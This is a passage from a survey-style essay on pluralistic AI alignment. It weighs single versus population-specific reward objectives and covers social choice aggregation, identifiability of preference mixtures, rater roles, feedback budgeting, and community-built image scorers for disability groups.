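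The measurements fit the premise about influence. HPSv2, a score that other researchers derived from large-scale human comparisons, had a rank correlation of only 0.02 to 0.17 with the three community leads' ratings, while the communities' own scorers reached 0.22 to 0.50. These figures show that a general score misses what the leads want, but the claim that the leads are entitled to set the standard is a moral premise that correlations cannot establish.

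The argument also covers only a group's depiction of itself. It gives the group no authority over how its neighbours appear, over matters of fact, or over its own members. A community may prefer pictures of blind professionals, but someone illustrating a report on unemployment among blind people needs a different picture. The family-first population may have a special claim to say how its households look in pictures, but this does not entitle it to decide whether the woman takes the job. Even for pictures, someone must decide who speaks for the group and guard against turning the preferred image into a new stereotype.

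### Aggregation as a hidden political choice

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should combine human judgments using social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
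|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules choose three different winners:

- **Borda count** gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- **Instant runoff** eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
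- **Ranked pairs** looks at head-to-head majorities. Here they form a cycle: A beats B 12–11, B beats C 13–10, and C beats A 15–8. The rule drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, which leaves B in first place.

Pooled Bradley-Terry training follows the Borda ranking, so it would put C first. The developer may never have considered which voting rule to use.

The example supports the following argument:

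1. Reasonable rules for combining the same judgments give different results.
2. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing whose judgments prevail, which is a political decision that needs a justification.
3. Pooled training makes this decision without stating it.
4. Therefore, developers should make the decision openly.

Pooled training involves other hidden decisions. When two principles conflict, annotators have some freedom to decide which matters more, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) concludes that current methods leave too much of this freedom unscrutinised. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's judgments cannot replace moral choices and only moves them elsewhere, often opaquely.

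The argument establishes a duty of openness, which a single objective can meet. Conitzer and colleagues themselves propose, as one option, training a model to predict how any individual evaluator would rate an answer, applying it to a representative sample of people, and combining the predicted ratings by a stated rule. This produces an aggregate objective whose method is visible. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise objects that when developers average values and call the result "democratic", they obscure legitimate differences, but it accepts that aggregation can in principle preserve disagreement.

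Separate objectives also involve political decisions, because whoever draws the boundaries between populations decides which disagreements the objectives record. If a developer divides people by country, for example, each country's objective averages over disagreements between generations.

Conitzer and colleagues do think separate systems are sometimes appropriate. When friends disagree strongly about where to eat, splitting up can be better than making a minority go to a restaurant they dislike. The same reasoning applies to the chilli case, since one person can eat a hot curry without affecting someone who prefers a mild one.

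### The argument from the field's assumptions

Some critics argue that alignment researchers assume one set of values will do for everyone and seldom defend that assumption. These critics therefore place the burden of proof on those who want a single objective.

The main evidence is the review in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which found that 91% of 94 papers named no specific group of people whose values should be followed, and 79% neither defined nor described values. The review started with four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and sorted these by citation count. It then discarded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, which left the 94. Two annotators from a team of five read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

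The 91% figure is approximate. The annotators agreed about 80% of the time on whether a paper states whose values it uses, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Annotators can easily agree by chance when nearly every paper gets the same answer. The sample also starts from four papers in one research tradition and ends in 2024, so it underrepresents newer work on pluralism. The reviewers do not claim that their review is complete.

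A paper on a training algorithm may reasonably not say whose values the method serves, because the algorithm would work on any group's labels. One paper in the sample gives this reason explicitly, describing its approach as agnostic about the ethical paradigm and the user's preferences. Another, by contrast, states that its procedure follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly its own labellers and researchers.

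Even if the whole field assumed that values are universal, the assumption could still be true. The review gives good reason to require developers to say whose judgments they used, but that doesn't settle whether those judgments need separate objectives.

### Values that hold for everyone

If everyone has a right to protection from violence, a model should not help with violence even in a population that approves of it. Gabriel argues on similar grounds against a naive cultural relativism that would accept any society's conception of justice or let whoever governs a territory decide how to use AI there.

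The argument supports a common standard for some questions, but not one objective for every question, since no universal value determines how much chilli to use. Even where a universal standard exists, the argument doesn't justify a *pooled* objective, because a pooled score would include any prejudice that most labellers shared. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that a model designed to resist a prevailing prejudice could be accused of failing to represent human values, because it rejects attitudes that many people hold. A universalist therefore needs some check on the labels, whether they come from everyone or from one population.

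Apparent agreement on universal values can also be partly verbal. Gabriel discusses Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but substantive disagreement about what these principles mean and how to apply them. Two populations could both endorse fairness while one takes it to concern only procedures and the other also cares who ends up better off.

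### Equal treatment

1. A model should treat people equally.
2. A model that gives people different answers to the same question because of their group does not treat them equally.
3. Therefore, it should give everyone the same answer.

The chilli case shows that this notion of equal treatment is too strict. Giving everyone a mild recipe suits one population and ignores the other's tastes. AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. On that view, a model treats people equally by applying one standard to all their claims, even though that standard can lead to different answers.

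The objection is much stronger when the correct answer does not depend on the user's group, such as when someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. It is also stronger when the model assigns the group itself. Suppose two women describe the same job offer, and the model guesses from their names that they come from different populations, then encourages one to think about her ambitions and reminds the other only of her duties. The second woman gets worse help because of a label she did not choose.

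A defender of separate objectives can reply that users should choose the perspective, and that the model should present several if they do not. This removes the unequal treatment, but a population-specific objective then becomes a standard that anyone may consult instead of one the model applies to people because of who they are.

### Injustice inside a group

Suppose most people in the family-first population expect daughters, but not sons, to give up work for their parents. A model trained on an objective learned from this majority would repeat that expectation. If the model were widely used, it would give the expectation more authority and harm daughters. If developers should not strengthen unjust arrangements, they should not train a model on this objective.

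Gabriel similarly argues that developers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even those with widespread support. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices. Ali and colleagues measured low agreement within groups, so what a developer records as a population's judgment may be the view of a slim majority.

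A single objective has the same problem. The pooled data may support daughters who object, but only if enough outsiders happen to agree with them, and the pooled majority has its own prejudices. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar arrangement for an unjust one. The objection therefore applies to treating any majority, local or global, as the final authority over the people it outvotes. If users can choose among several standards, a daughter can at least consult one that her own community rejects.

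### Divided public discussion

Citizens who must make decisions together need to hear views they disagree with. A model that answers each population by that population's own standard may shield people from those views, which would make those decisions harder. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that a system should not dissolve a disagreement by echoing a user's contested opinion. Conitzer and colleagues warn that multiple AI systems could divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals could come into conflict. They do not measure either risk.

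A pooled model can also keep opposing views out of sight, by giving everyone the majority's answer.

Separate scores can help people reach a joint position. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an AI mediator that drafts statements meant to capture a group's stance. The mediator improves its drafts using reward models and an explicit rule for combining participants' rankings, and revises them in response to criticism. The danger to public discussion therefore comes mainly from showing each population only its own answer.

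### One standard for a shared system

1. Some systems exercise power over a whole society, and people cannot opt out of them.
2. Those who run such a system owe everyone under it a justification that people with different beliefs could accept.
3. Separate standards for separate groups cannot provide that justification.
4. Therefore, the system needs one public standard.

Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a single system that the US federal government uses for all its citizens. They write that adopting two systems would amount to splitting the country.

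People who disagree about morality could still share a standard through what Rawls calls an *overlapping consensus*, in which they accept the same principles for a limited subject, each for their own religious or philosophical reasons. Gabriel applies this idea to AI and concludes that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, without first establishing the true moral theory. He also considers democratic procedures and Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or social position. He suggests that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out.

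In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that when AI systems play a part in a society's major institutions, they must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. In a talk at the University of Oxford, he proposed that AI follow principles that result from fair processes.

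This gives a strong reason for a single standard in public institutions, but a pooled reward model would not automatically meet that standard, because fitting a score to whoever labelled the data is not a process that affected people had reason to accept. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles all fail to give morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy.

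The premise that separate standards cannot be publicly justified is also too sweeping. One public rule may allow variation, as a law protecting religious freedom does. A public hospital can use the same rule for everyone to decide who needs treatment first and still offer several menus. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, so the case for one standard in a government system does not directly apply to a personal assistant.

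### A common minimum with variation above it

One way to reconcile many of these arguments is to set standards that every population's objective must meet and let the objectives differ on everything else. These standards must be constraints rather than terms in a weighted sum, because in a sum a high score elsewhere could offset a serious violation.

Bao and colleagues propose a similar order, in which hard constraints on safety, legality and privacy come first. If a stable disagreement about values remains, the system may present several positions, adapt to a legitimate context, or refer the decision to a participatory process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also allows the relevant principles to vary somewhat with local customs and contexts.

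Human rights are the most developed candidate for the minimum. Gabriel notes that scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, the kind of convergence an overlapping consensus requires. But he also describes a trade-off. Rights against interference have wide support but resolve few questions. They might stop a model from helping the parents hide their daughter's passport, but would not settle whether she should take the job. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support worldwide. Human rights doctrine also mainly concerns what states owe individuals, so someone has to work out what it requires of a model giving advice.

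### Who sets the minimum

The people who write the minimum decide which disagreements a model may respect. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents and found that corporations and private industry had produced the largest share, and that Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. If a few employees of one developer write the minimum, it becomes an aggregate objective based on a tiny sample and applied to the most serious questions.

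A vote would have more legitimacy, but someone must first decide who is eligible, whether individuals or states vote, and which rule combines the votes. Settling those questions by another vote raises the same questions again, a regress Gabriel acknowledges. He recommends a process that includes everyone willing to cooperate, produces detailed guidance, and allows for the possibility that a whole society is morally mistaken. No procedure can fully justify its own starting point, but developers can publish the first version and give the people it affects a way to change it.

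People who agree on the wording of the minimum may still interpret it differently. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle how they should be applied, and cites findings that they conflict or fail to favour either answer in a substantial portion of preference-labelling data. Suppose the minimum forbids a model from assisting coercion, and the parents ask for help with a letter reminding their daughter of everything they gave up for her. Annotators may disagree about whether the letter is emotional pressure or an honest appeal. Whoever resolves such cases sets part of the minimum, so their rulings need to be as public as the principles.

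The middle position shares these problems with a single objective. A developer using one objective also has to decide what the model will refuse to do, and often has to write that policy without any broader process.

In the chilli case, the minimum covers little beyond food safety and allergies. Beyond that minimum, the model should follow the cook's own taste. A population's score is only a guess at that taste, and asking the cook can give a better answer.

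In the job offer case, the minimum rules out threats, deception and false statements about the woman's legal rights. Within those limits, the model can present the arguments for career and for family, or answer from a tradition she names, but the decision remains hers whichever population she belongs to.

The answer changes if a state employment service uses the model to decide who must accept a distant job or lose benefits. Whether caring for parents is a valid excuse is then a matter of public policy, and every applicant is entitled to the same rule.

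## Choosing the populations and who speaks for them

The woman with the job offer belongs to several populations. She is under thirty, a citizen of one country and a member of a church, and her choices may resemble those of strangers who share none of these traits. A developer who wants a separate objective for people like her must decide which of these facts defines her population and whose judgments can represent it.

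There are four main ways to define a population:

| Definition | Data it requires | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic label, such as age or ethnicity | Each rater's answers to demographic questions | Members disagree widely, and combining labels leaves few raters in each cell |
| Country | Judgments from a sample of residents, ideally drawn as for a national survey | The national figure hides regional, religious and generational differences |
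| Self-organised community, such as a forum or an association | Membership records and members' judgments | Active members outweigh quiet ones, and people who left are missing |
| Group inferred from feedback | Rater identifiers and several choices from each rater | The group may match no real constituency, and other groupings may explain the choices equally well |

Demographic labels and countries show clearly whom an objective covers. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using them to define and audit a reference population, without assuming that its members share one viewpoint. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) objects to fixed groups because a person's preferences vary with context and annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

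Members of a community have usually chosen to join, and they can discuss what they want. But members of a gardening forum may disagree about parental duty. Upvotes are also weak evidence of what members value, since people can engage with a post without endorsing it. When a population is defined by a role, such as nurse or patient, a nurse's answer may reflect her duties at work and differ from what she would choose for herself.

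### Small cells and overlapping groups

Narrower groups hide less disagreement but contain fewer raters. Suppose a developer divides 1,095 raters by two genders, two countries, five age bands and three political leanings. This makes 60 groups of about 18 people each, if the raters are spread evenly. If half of the 18 people in a group answer yes to a question, the standard error of that 50% is about 12 percentage points.

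A common remedy is partial pooling, which moves each small group's estimate toward the overall average:

estimate = λ · (group average) + (1 − λ) · (overall average), where λ = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of raters in the group, and k is the variance within groups divided by the variance between them. Suppose 14 of a group's 20 raters prefer output A, compared with 50% overall, and groups typically differ by about 10 points. Then k is about 25, λ is 0.44, and the group's estimate falls from 70% to 59%. This adjustment protects against chance differences, but it also pulls a small group with unusual values toward the majority, which separate objectives were meant to prevent.

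Overlapping groups cause a different problem. A Black conservative woman belongs to at least three demographic groups, so a weighted sum over all of them counts her at least three times. Wu and Bodhwani point out that simple population weighting works only if the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone.

### The stereotyping objection

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) warn in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* that aligning a model to a group risks stereotyping its members by assuming they are alike. Training can add to the stereotyping even when the group's ratings are accurate. Suppose 55% of one population and 45% of another prefer the family-first answer to the career-first one. With η = 1, the reward gaps are +0.20 and −0.20. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and β = 0.1, the exact solution gives the family-first answer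 88% of the time to the first population and 12% to the second, so a 10-point difference in preferences becomes a 76-point difference in the model's answers.

An aggregate objective assumes even more sameness among people, but it does not attribute a view to someone because of her ethnicity or country.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh replace demographic labels with each person's own values. They gave 959 people in the United States a 57-item questionnaire that scores 19 values, and selected 152 varied profiles for testing. For each request, their method picks the two values that are both relevant to the question and important to the person. Models given these two values matched people's profiles better than models given their age, gender, politics and ethnicity, and better than models given the full profile, so selecting the relevant values mattered. The researchers scored answers against the value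 profiles, so the result shows that demographics are a poor substitute for values, but not that users preferred the answers.

### Training models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences between groups carry over into trained models. The 1,095 participants each rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see a wide range of problematic text. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

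A regression that included country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity found several differences besides the gender gap on toxicity and the ethnic gap on emotional awareness described earlier:

- Men rated responses 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did.
- Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated them 58% more sensitive than White participants did.
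- People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than younger participants did.

The regression models ordered categories, so these percentages probably describe the odds of a higher rating and not points on the scale.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), repeated the training with seven base models, and had GPT-4o-mini score the outputs. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and those trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on it than those trained on Black participants'.

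These results show that the source of the ratings changes a model's behaviour, but not which model served its own group better, because GPT-4o-mini judged them all by one standard. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could score lower on that standard and still suit Black users.

The researchers also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The figures are changes relative to a model without this training:

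| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging the ratings did almost as well, even though it leaves one label per response. Requiring full agreement did worst, but it discards about 85% of the responses, so lack of data may explain much of its result. All five methods produce a single model, so the comparison is stronger evidence for preserving information about disagreement than for using separate objectives.

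Other technical choices affected the results as much as the choice of group did, or more. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale and by 0.198 with a binary one. When the researchers trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and another common method, GRPO, reduced it by 0.020. Their sample underrepresents conservatives, gender minorities and older adults.

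### Inferring groups from choices

A developer without suitable labels can look for groups in the choices themselves. Chakraborty and colleagues use a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for data with hidden categories:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each rater, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model assigns to that rater's choices. Repeat this for every reward model, and assign the rater to the one with the highest product.
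3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons made by its assigned raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose a rater makes five choices. The first reward model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.121. The second gives them 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.021. The rater joins the first group because its model has the higher product, although the second model predicted the fourth choice better. A softer version would count the rater's data toward both groups, with weights of 85% and 15% if the groups are equally large.

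When both steps are exact, neither can make the models fit the data worse, so the procedure eventually settles on a grouping. That grouping may be poor, so developers should try several starting points. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the procedure placed all the raters correctly after four rounds on each of three datasets. However, the raters were again simulated, and the researchers had set the number of groups to the correct value, two.

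Membership in a group can predict people's choices well even if the members don't form a community or share a value. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking that the group reappears in resampled data, that it helps predict answers to new questions, and that it predicts better than simple labels or a few earlier answers do. They also suggest asking people to confirm any name given to the group, such as "traditionalists".

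### How many comparisons each rater must make

The procedure returns groups even when the data cannot identify them. In an example from *MoPLEx* (2026), half of a population ranks four outputs in the order A, B, C, D and the other half in the order B, A, D, C. If each person makes one comparison, A and B split the votes evenly, as do C and D, and everyone prefers both A and B to either C or D. A population split between the orders A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D would produce the same results, so adding raters would not distinguish the two populations.

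A second comparison from each person can distinguish the two populations. Everyone who picks A over B also picks C over D in the first population, but D over C in the second. Two comparisons are enough here because the developer knows there are two equal groups whose members always follow their rankings.

When people answer less reliably, asking them the same question twice helps to separate noise from lasting disagreement. Let p_i be the probability that person i picks A, and let X₁ and X₂ be that person's two answers, each equal to 1 for A and 0 for B. If the answers are independent given p_i, and p_i does not change between them, then

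Cov(X₁, X₂) = E[p_i²] − (E[p_i])² = Var(p_i)

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) uses a covariance identity to prove that repeated answers identify persistent disagreement. It also shows that an option to abstain reveals how many people have no clear preference, which a forced choice conceals.

In the earlier 80/20 example, the groups pick A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A gets 74% of single answers, and 65% of people pick it twice. If everyone had the same 74% chance, only 55% would pick it twice. The difference gives the variance in people's probabilities, about 0.10, but not the groups' sizes or their separate probabilities. A 70/30 split with probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.25 would give the same two figures. If the developer knows that there are exactly two groups of equal size, the two probabilities are the mean plus and minus the square root of the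 variance. Otherwise the developer needs a third answer from each person. About 58% of people would pick A three times under the 80/20 split and 60% under the 70/30 split, so telling the splits apart would take many raters.

Full rankings carry more information than pairs. *MoPLEx* reports that mixtures of k groups are not identifiable when each observation ranks 2k − 1 or fewer outputs, so two groups need rankings of at least four outputs and three groups need at least six. This result assumes the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. When the paper's synthetic test had three or four groups, clustering from pairs was no better than guessing.

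*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability, which requires a unique answer for every possible mixture, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions with zero probability. A developer who relies on generic identifiability with one comparison per person must trust the Bradley-Terry formula, because any number of groups could produce the observed split on a single question. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related limit on measuring how divided people are. Without annotator information, no estimator that minimises an average loss can consistently recover how much reward gaps vary between people.

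The number of comparisons needed depends on the structure of people's preferences. If everyone's scores combine r shared patterns, *Preference Completion* (2015) shows that each user must supply at least about r(1 + number of items / number of users) comparisons. With two patterns, 1,000 items and 10,000 users, that is 2.2 comparisons per user. The number proven to be enough is larger by a logarithmic factor, about 87 in this case, so a practical dataset may need far more.

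Other structures require more comparisons from each person. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) assumes that each person prefers items close to a personal ideal, and that everyone shares an unknown distance measure in d dimensions. When the items are in general position, d or fewer comparisons per person give no information about that shared measure, however many people answer.

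Repeated answers can also show how strongly people feel, which matters for ranking outputs by average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task. They show that a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ) is enough to detect a utility gap of Δ and, in the worst case, is needed. A simpler method needs at least on the order of 1/Δ². Their result assumes that choice sharpness η is fixed, so it does not show how to tell a careful chooser from someone who cares more.

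### Matching disagreement without groups

Halpern and colleagues avoid the identification problem with the approach mentioned earlier, a collection of reward functions whose votes match people's choices. In such an *ensemble*, the functions r₁, …, r_k have weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1, and each votes for the output it scores higher. The ensemble's predicted share for y₁ over y₂ is

p̂ = Σ_j α_j · 1[ r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂) ]

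where 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If p is the actual share of people who prefer y₁, the ensemble is *ε-pairwise calibrated* when the average of (p̂ − p)² is at most ε.

Predicting the share of people who choose each option in a pair, with an average squared error of at most ε, requires on the order of 1/ε reward functions. To see why, suppose every person's choices follow some reward function. Draw k people at random and give their functions equal weight. If a share p of people choose the first option in a pair, the variance of the predicted share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected average squared error is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one possible draw does that well. For ε = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points, 25 functions are enough. Halving the typical error would take 100 functions.

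The argument proves that a small ensemble exists but does not show how to find it. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is intractable in general (NP-hard), even for one prompt with all the true shares known. Their practical method adds reward models one at a time, training each on the remaining error. In their experiments, these ensembles were better calibrated than the best possible single reward function.

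They also show how to remove functions that disagree with the population unusually often, though this makes calibration somewhat worse. The guarantee is weak when people are deeply divided, because the threshold for removal is at least twice the lowest disagreement rate any function can achieve. If even the best function disagrees with people's choices 40% of the time, a function must disagree more than 80% of the time to count as an outlier. Removing functions also involves a value judgment, because a small population with distinctive values can look like an outlier.

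An ensemble can match how often people choose each answer even if none of its functions reflects anyone's views. In the *MoPLEx* example, functions that rank the outputs A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D would be perfectly calibrated to a population in which nobody holds either ranking. Such an ensemble is acceptable if the aim is to reproduce those frequencies, but its calibration gives a developer no basis for saying that one of the functions represents a particular group.

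### Who may speak for a group

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgment can play: extension, evidence and authority. Each role calls for different raters and a different way of handling disagreement.

- **Extension:** the rater applies the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to review. Suitable raters agree with the developer, who can overrule them.
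- **Evidence:** the rater provides information about something other than the developer's own opinion. If the question is whether a medical answer is accurate, the developer should choose experts. If it is what a community finds offensive, the developer needs a representative sample or people who know the community well.
- **Authority:** the rater has standing to help decide how the model behaves. This standing comes from who the raters are, so their decision counts even if the developer thinks it mistaken.

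Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority merely by being an annotator. A random or representative group has a better claim to authority if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. In the community-scorer project, a single lead rated images for each disability community. Each lead could offer good evidence of what their community wants, but would need some further basis, such as the community's consent, to have authority.

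The meaning of disagreement also depends on the raters' role. If raters were detecting a fact, the low agreement Ali and colleagues found within groups would be a reason to doubt the ratings. When raters report a community's preferences, their disagreement is part of the information being collected, and Coyne recommends recording the percentage on each side rather than a majority label. If raters are exercising authority, whether the majority should prevail is a question of fairness.

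Raters can either apply a developer's standard to more cases or set a standard on behalf of a population, and confusing these roles defeats the purpose of consulting the population. OpenAI's researchers openly aligned InstructGPT, a 2022 model, to their own preferences, and one test they used to select raters was at least 75% agreement with their own labels. That test suits raters who apply the developer's standard. If a developer recruited people to represent a religious minority and then used the same test, it would remove members for holding the values they were recruited to represent. Advertising the result as the minority's own standard would also shift responsibility for harmful outputs onto people who had little control over them.

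Representation and diversity are different goals. A sample used to estimate a community's views should include the community's subgroups in proportion to their size. A panel that looks for possible harms should include many kinds of experience, even rare ones, because people with those experiences may recognise harms that outsiders miss.

Coyne advises developers to separate the qualities they ask about and choose a role for each. For example, doctors could provide evidence about medical accuracy, while a representative panel decides how the model should discuss care for ageing parents. Inferred groups can supply evidence about patterns of choice, but their members do not know they belong and cannot appoint a representative.

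### Dividing a limited feedback budget

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 comparisons from two populations that make up 80% and 20% of users. Dividing the comparisons proportionally gives standard errors of up to 1.8 percentage points for the larger population and 3.5 for the smaller, while dividing them equally gives up to 2.2 for both. Under either plan, the developer allocates comparisons without considering whose answers it can already predict.

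Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with an AI model's predictions of everyone's choices and replace some of them with human answers. Each person's utility, U_i, is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. A human answer counts as having no error. The method selects answers to maximise

Σ_i w_i · (U_i + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

The weight w_i reflects a person's priority, and members of a chosen target group get γ times the weight of everyone else. With ρ = 1, gains count equally however well the labels already represent a person, while lower values of ρ favour people the labels represent poorly. The approximate benefit of one more human answer is the error it is expected to remove, multiplied by w_i · (U_i + 0.5)^(ρ−1). The method repeatedly picks the answer with the largest benefit and updates that person's utility.

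With ρ = −5, the same reduction in error counts 58% more for someone whose utility is 0.77 than for someone at 0.87. With γ = 2, the reduction counts twice as much for a member of the target group, which outweighs that difference.

Because nobody knows the human answer in advance, Ding and colleagues estimate the error from the predictions of three other AI models. If the original model gives one option a 90% chance and the others average 40%, the estimated squared error is 0.49. If all four models give it 90%, the estimate is 0.09. But if only 10% of people in the population would actually choose that option, the true error is 0.73. If every model's predictions for a population are wrong in the same way, the method may therefore collect few human answers from it. Asking some questions at random would help detect these shared errors.

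The researchers tested the method offline on survey data and on synthetic personas with synthetic preferences. Their main target group was a random 10% of the personas. On the African persona collection, human answers to 20% of the comparisons gave these average utilities, in per cent:

| Selection method | All personas | Worst-represented 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human answers | 81.87 | 77.05 | 80.96 |
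| Random selection | 85.53 | 81.81 | 84.87 |
| Welfare method, γ = 1, ρ = 1 | 90.38 | 87.53 | 90.39 |
| Welfare method, γ = 2, ρ = −5 | 90.24 | 87.11 | 94.43 |

Giving the target group priority raised its utility by 4 points and slightly lowered that of the other groups. Their utility fell more with γ = 2 and ρ = 1, when the target group received more than a third of the budget.

These figures measure label quality. The choice of priorities made little difference to the model trained on those labels. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings of γ and ρ, no utility measure varied by more than 0.13 percentage points for personas included in training. The welfare method's advantage over random selection was at least 0.37 points, so choosing informative questions affected the trained model more than deciding whom to favour.

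## Building a metric for each population

After choosing a population and collecting its judgments, a developer has to turn those judgments into a score for outputs that nobody in the population has seen. The community scorers for AI-generated images illustrate the whole process, which began with each community's own account of how it wants to appear and ended with tests of the finished scores.

### Three disability communities and their scorers

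Three advocacy organisations took part in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*. One represents blind people and people with low vision in Kenya, one represents people of short stature in Kenya, and one represents people with dwarfism in the United States.

Each organisation first assembled 400 photographs of its community and sorted them into three to five themes, such as education and employment. Each photograph had a written description and a list of its important details. The blind community's organisation, which serves more than 3,000 learners, started with a workshop for 16 people with visual impairments and then consulted more than 50 members over three months. By the end, the person leading the work could say that the community's priorities were for images to show learners with their hands correctly placed on a device, blind and sighted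 pupils studying together, and a range of school activities. An image that did this well would get a high rating even if the braille machine was imperfectly drawn. The researchers regard this consultation as the source of the lead's authority, in Coyne's sense, to rate images for the community.

The researchers then drew 100 descriptions from each library and ran them through three image generators of differing quality, producing 300 images per community. Before the lead rated each image from 1 to 5, the researchers screened out, where they could, violent or sexual images, malformed bodies, images that left out the disability, and demeaning additions such as elf ears. The scorers' training data therefore contained few of the worst failures, and the researchers have not validated the scorers as detectors of extreme harm.

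The researchers built the scorers from Phi-4-Multimodal, a 4.6-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each community, using 70% of the ratings for training and 30% to select the best version. Given an image and its prompt, the model outputs a number from 1 to 5, and training raises the probability of the number the lead chose. Each run took between two and three and a half hours on one graphics processor, so a new scorer mainly requires the community's time.

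### Agreement with the leads

To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for the blind community and another 40 that the other two communities shared. The leads rated 90 to 120 of the resulting images for each community.

The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the metric's ranking of the images matched the lead's. A pair of images counts as an agreement if both rankings put it in the same order, and as a disagreement if they don't. τ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

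| Metric | What it is meant to measure | Blind and low vision, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match between image and prompt | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | General human preference | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | Match between image and prompt, as rated by a multimodal model | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| VQ² | Consistency of answers to questions about the image | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
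| CAIRE | Cultural relevance | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 without fine-tuning | The community's preferred representation | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community's own scorer | The community's preferred representation | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Leaving ties aside, the communities' own scorers put 61%, 68% and 75% of pairs in the same order as the lead.

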